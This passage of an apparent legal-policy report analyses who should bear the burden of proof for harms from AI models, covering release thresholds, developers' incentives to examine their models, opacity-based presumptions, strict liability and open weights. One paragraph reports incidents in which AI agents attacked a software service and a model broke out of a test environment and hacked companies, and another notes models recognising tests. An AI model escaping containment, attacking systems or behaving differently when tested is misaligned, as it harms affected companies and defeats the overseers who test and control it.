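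Kaplow takes benefits into account for both kinds of error. Suppose a model brings a benefit B whether or not it is dangerous, and a dangerous one also does harm H. Withholding a safe model loses B, and releasing a dangerous one causes a net loss of H − B, so release is justified when the probability of danger is below B/H. If the potential harm is 100 times the benefit, that threshold is 1 percent. If an expert puts the harm at only 20 times the benefit, the threshold is 5 percent, and an audit that puts the probability of danger between 1 and 5 percent now justifies release. People who disagree about who should have to prove safety may therefore be disagreeing about how bad the worst case is.

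Requiring a regulator to act on a 1 percent chance of danger is the same as requiring the developer to prove safety with 99 percent confidence. The right threshold depends on how the harm of allowing a dangerous model compares with the harm of restricting a safe one. Better interpretability changes neither harm, so it doesn't move the threshold. It helps by moving the estimated probability of danger closer to 0 or 1, so that fewer cases fall near the threshold. Higher stakes alone don't justify a stricter rule either, because making both harms ten times larger leaves the threshold unchanged.

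A low threshold also gives officials a lot of power. Kaplow points out that a government can concentrate its resources on a political opponent, and that a demanding standard of proof offers some protection against this. A regulator that may block any model with a 1 percent chance of danger could block almost any model it wanted to, including one from a company that had criticized the government.

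The formula doesn't apply to the man's lawsuit, which concerns past conduct. Kaplow argues that what matters in such cases is how the prospect of liability affects people beforehand. That prospect deters harmful conduct, but it also discourages harmless conduct by people who fear being wrongly held liable. If developers often had to pay for injuries that their models didn't cause, they might stop their chatbots from answering household questions at all.

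### What developers choose to find out

In Hay and Spier's model, moving the burden of proof doesn't change how careful people are, as long as the law requires an efficient level of care, because only careless people pay damages, whoever has to present the evidence. *Preponderance of Evidence* allows for imperfect evidence and unequal access to it, and finds that the "more likely than not" standard, combined with ordinary rules on admissible evidence, still gives people the strongest incentive to take care. That is a good reason to leave the standard of proof alone in ordinary negligence claims.

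However, AI developers can also influence how much evidence exists. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage leading developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. This is especially worrying because everyone else relies on those developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem, and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check, before harm occurs, whether developers are investigating properly.

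### Moving the burden toward developers

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes that courts presume a defect when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane wants responsibility to depend on what each party knew or should have known about the system's tendencies.

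O'Keefe and Winter warn in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They hold that systems must not become more capable at the expense of scrutability, meaning people's ability to examine them. They cite the attack on Hugging Face, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems, and an incident in which Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. Their principle would imply that a developer shouldn't gain an advantage in court by building a model that nobody can examine.

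The following argument is constructed from these proposals, and none of these scholars necessarily accepts all of it.

1. Only the developer can examine the inside of a closed model.

An opponent can reply that having the weights isn't the same as understanding them. Rane accepts that if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even its creators are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong. But the developer, unlike the man, can rerun the exact version of the model, alter its activations and search its training records. Anthropic didn't need a complete explanation of Mythos 5 to find a training decision it later regretted.

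2. The developer can best foresee dangerous behavior but has too little reason to look for it.

This is Rane's paradox, but it doesn't describe every company. Anthropic kept investigating Mythos 5 and publicly withdrew its own July diagnosis. It did so by choice, though, and a company under more financial pressure might choose differently.

3. A court should therefore hold it against a developer that it failed to look.

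But nobody knows what the developer would have found, so its failure to look is weak evidence of whether the model had a defect. A better justification for the rule is that it would give developers a reason to look. Courts would then have to specify which examinations they expect. They could fairly fault a developer for skipping an inexpensive test that its competitors run, but not for failing to invent a new method.

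4. The developer should have to prove that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

The second half of Hilbert's rule requires the developer to prove a negative. It might have to retrain a large model in many different ways to show that none of the results was safer. Few developers could afford this, so the rule would often work like strict liability. A burden of production would be more reasonable. The developer would have to present its evidence of care and the alternatives it had considered, and the man would still have to persuade the court that one of those alternatives was better.

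### Letting a good examination satisfy the burden

A developer might accept the burden but argue that a thorough internal examination should meet it. This argument is also constructed. Rane comes closest to it, saying that a company should be able to rebut a presumption against it with evidence such as published analyses of the model's behavior and independent third-party tests on a representative sample of real uses.

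1. A developer that has examined its model thoroughly has done what the law can reasonably ask.

How much a developer's examination of its model should count depends on the question being decided. In a negligence claim, a thorough examination is strong evidence of care even if it missed the flaw. In a product liability claim, the plaintiff has to prove a defect, and the developer's effort doesn't make the product any less defective. Effort isn't enough for a release decision either, because that decision depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous after the examination. A supporter of moving the burden could limit the argument to negligence, where it is fairly convincing.

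2. Credit for examinations encourages developers to carry them out.

It also encourages them to choose favorable tests and leave the others unreported. Rane would require data and code that outsiders can verify, which would help. A court could also give credit only if the developer had registered its tests before running them and reported every result.

3. Internal evidence deserves more credit than behavioral evidence.

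Results so far don't support giving more weight to white-box evidence as a general rule. The three most successful tools in AuditBench, the test on models with planted behaviors, didn't use the models' internals. White-box evidence is more valuable when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because its behavior may then be misleading. It would be better to weigh evidence by the measured error rate of the method that produced it, whether or not that method uses the model's internals.

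The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), which Winter directs, describes a way to write such a condition into law. Under an "automatability trigger", a regulation would take effect only once AI had made it cheap to comply. The institute's sample text, for a hypothetical export rule, requires a tool that identifies the models the rule covers. The tool must have false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent, cost at most $10,000 per model and be available to every company on fair terms. LawAI lists automated interpretability among the safety tasks that AI could make cheaper.

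If a tool could find hidden flaws with the same accuracy, and 10 percent of new models had such flaws, a clean result would leave about a 0.1 percent chance of a flaw. That would satisfy even the 1 percent threshold for release. Nobody has shown that a current interpretability tool is that accurate, but a legislature could set the requirement now and let developers work toward it.

### Moving the burden back toward claimants

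If lawmakers helped claimants because AI was opaque, developers can ask them to withdraw that help as AI becomes easier to understand. The argument below was constructed for this report, although the European Commission's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have withheld its presumption in claimants' favor from some who had good access to evidence.

1. Lawmakers eased the burden of proof because claimants couldn't see how AI systems reached their results.

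Claimants have also struggled with systems that experts understood, such as DNA analysis programs, because someone else controlled the evidence. Interpretability doesn't solve that problem. Supporters of moving the burden can accept this and ask lawmakers to withdraw only the help that claimants received because models were opaque.

2. Interpretability research is making models less opaque.

Interpretability has explained some short answers, but most long agentic runs remain unexplained, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Models could therefore become more opaque overall even as the tools improve. The argument for moving the burden still holds if courts weaken a presumption only for the kinds of claim that the tools can settle.

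3. Presumptions based on opacity should therefore shrink.

These presumptions exist to help claimants, so the case for ending them depends on whether claimants can use the tools. In Hay and Spier's model, a tool that only the developer can use makes the developer's evidence cheaper, which strengthens the case for giving the developer the burden of production. A version of LawAI's trigger could answer this objection: a legislature could end the presumption for one kind of claim once claimants' experts could buy a tool with known error rates at a fixed maximum price.

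LawAI acknowledges that an official who opposes the regulation could undermine such a trigger by delaying certification that a suitable tool exists. In this version, delay would help claimants, but certifying a tool too early would take away a presumption they still needed. It might be better for a judge to decide whether a suitable tool exists after hearing evidence from both sides.

### Leaving the burden where it is

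Another option is strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless, so nobody has to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, cites Renee Henson as a defender of strict liability for catastrophic harm from AI, and cites Gabriel Weil's work on strict liability and punitive damages. Henson's and Weil's proposals are about liability, not specifically the burden of proof, so this argument too is partly this report's own construction.

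1. Whoever creates and controls a risk should pay for the harm that results.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because much of a model's benefit goes to people other than its developer, and negligence takes better account of this. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and cause $3 billion in harm, but its developer would earn only $2 billion. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it wouldn't release the model, even though society would be $7 billion better off with it. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes would reduce this problem, because ordinary injuries would still come under negligence.

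2. If fault doesn't matter, claimants don't have to look inside the model to prove it.

Claimants would still have to prove causation. The man can use his transcript and hospital records to do this, but if the developer, another company and the user all contributed to the answer, somebody has to divide the cost. Hilbert describes compensation schemes that avoid much of this work. About 60 percent of the U.S. vaccine fund's awards come from settlements, in which the government pays without concluding that the vaccine was to blame. A fund for AI injuries could compensate the man without anyone examining the model, but the developer wouldn't learn from it what to fix.

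3. Progress in interpretability is therefore no reason to move the burden of proof.

This leaves out the decision to release a model. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent one. The best reply is that safety regulation should deal with release separately, which is close to Ramakrishnan's own view of what tort law can't do.

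Claimants who have to prove fault could also get some help without internal evidence. Ramakrishnan would let a negligence claim reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or if it clearly fell short of the safety that people can legitimately expect, as the bleach answer probably did.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts infer human fault from how a system observably operates. Courts would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the care people took. This could be practical when nobody can examine the model's internals. But Mythos 5's written reasoning led Anthropic to the wrong diagnosis, so courts that use this approach should give more weight to what a system did than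 to the reasons it wrote down.

### A developer that stops looking

Suppose a developer faces $100 million in claims over its chatbot's advice and has to decide whether to fund an internal examination. Without one, the claimants have a 20 percent chance of winning. An examination is equally likely to find a defect, which would raise their chance to 80 percent, or some other cause, which would lower it to 5 percent. Examining the chatbot would therefore raise the developer's expected payout from $20 million to $42.5 million. Its lawyers might well advise against it, much as Idaho's lawyers advised the state to stop testing its benefits formula during a lawsuit.

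A rule that counted failure to examine the model against the developer could reverse the calculation. If the claimants then had a 90 percent chance of winning, not examining the model would cost the developer an expected $90 million. The developer might respond by examining the model only superficially, so the law would have to define an adequate examination. According to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence must be kept.

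In this example, credit for a good examination would not give the developer enough reason to look. Even if a clean result ended the claims altogether, looking would still cost an expected $40 million, twice as much as not looking. Credit would work better before anyone was injured, when the developer could still fix whatever it found.

If the presumption against developers weakened as models became less opaque, a developer's incentive to continue interpretability research would depend on how courts measured opacity. A developer would gain nothing by stopping its research if the presumption lasted until claimants could examine its own model. But if courts considered only the general state of the field, competitors' tools could weaken the presumption against a developer that had no tools that worked on its own model.

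Under strict liability, a developer would no longer have to fear that examining its model would reveal carelessness, but it would still have a reason not to look, because an examination might link the model to injuries that nobody had yet blamed on it. This supports Ramakrishnan's doubt that liability rules can solve the problem. A regulator would address it more directly by requiring examinations before any lawsuit began.

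### A model anyone can inspect

If the developer publishes the model's weights, the case for making it produce activations becomes weak, since the claimant's expert can compute them herself. But the developer should still have to produce its training data and internal records if the claim depends on a decision it made in training, because publishing the weights doesn't reveal them.

A good examination by the developer would be less useful here, because it covers only the version the developer released. Another company might have removed the safeguards before offering the model to the man. Hilbert would then reduce the original developer's liability and increase that of whoever made the change. An expert could check whether the change mattered by running the man's prompt many times on both versions. She could do this without a court order if the other company had published its version too.

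Open weights provide the strongest case for moving the burden back toward claimants, because anyone can download the model. But some claimants can't afford an expert to examine it, and they would lose the most if a court ended the presumption in claimants' favor just because the weights were public. The presumption should weaken only if the claimant has access to an expert as well as to the weights.

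The principle that burdens should follow risk and control doesn't settle who should bear the burden for an open model, because the developer created the risk and then gave up control. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could move some responsibility to the companies and people who use the model. That is reasonable for a large company, but much less so for someone who could cause a disaster and couldn't pay for the damage.

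The release decision is also different for published weights, because a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them. Suppose wrongly blocking a model does 1 unit of harm. Wrongly releasing a dangerous model might do 9 units if the developer hosts it and can withdraw it after the first serious incident, but 99 if the developer publishes the weights. The developer should then withhold the model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 10 percent for hosting, or above 1 percent for publication. An audit that left a 2.8 percent chance of a dangerous flaw would therefore justify hosting the model but not publishing it.

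### A small company with no access to the model

Suppose the man got his advice from a home-repair app run by two people, who built it on a large developer's closed model. They wrote the app's instructions but can't see the model's weights, activations or training data.

Placing the burden on whoever sold the product would require them to explain a model they can't examine. Hay and Spier note that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay something to settle even a meritless claim, because settling costs less than proving the case. If an examination cost $200,000, the app's owners might have to pay a good deal to anyone with a plausible transcript. The U.S. law on cleaning up polluted sites, one of Hilbert's models for dividing responsibility, would also be hard on the owners. Under that law, each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise, and the owners couldn't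 show how much of the answer came from the model's training.

It would be fairer to make the owners produce evidence only about what they control. In Hilbert's scheme, a company that deploys a model answers for the audience it chose, the instructions and safeguards it set, and the warnings it gave. The owners can produce their logs and rerun the man's prompt with and without their own instructions. The model's developer should keep the burden of producing internal evidence.

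A good examination by the developer could help the owners show that they chose the model carefully, but not that their own instructions were safe. Without a safety case for the model, the owners might not have enough information to rely on it.

The owners know little more about the model than the man does. If they compensated him and then sued the developer to recover the money, their case for a presumption based on opacity would be nearly as strong as his. The EU's presumptions wouldn't apply to them, because only individuals can claim under that directive.

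Strict liability could bankrupt the owners before they recovered anything from the developer, and the man might then receive nothing. Hilbert mentions the common insurance fund that all nuclear operators must pay into. If AI had a similar fund, the owners would pay a premium in advance and the man could collect without suing them. The fund could then seek repayment from the developer, and it could afford an examination of the model much more easily than two people with an app could.
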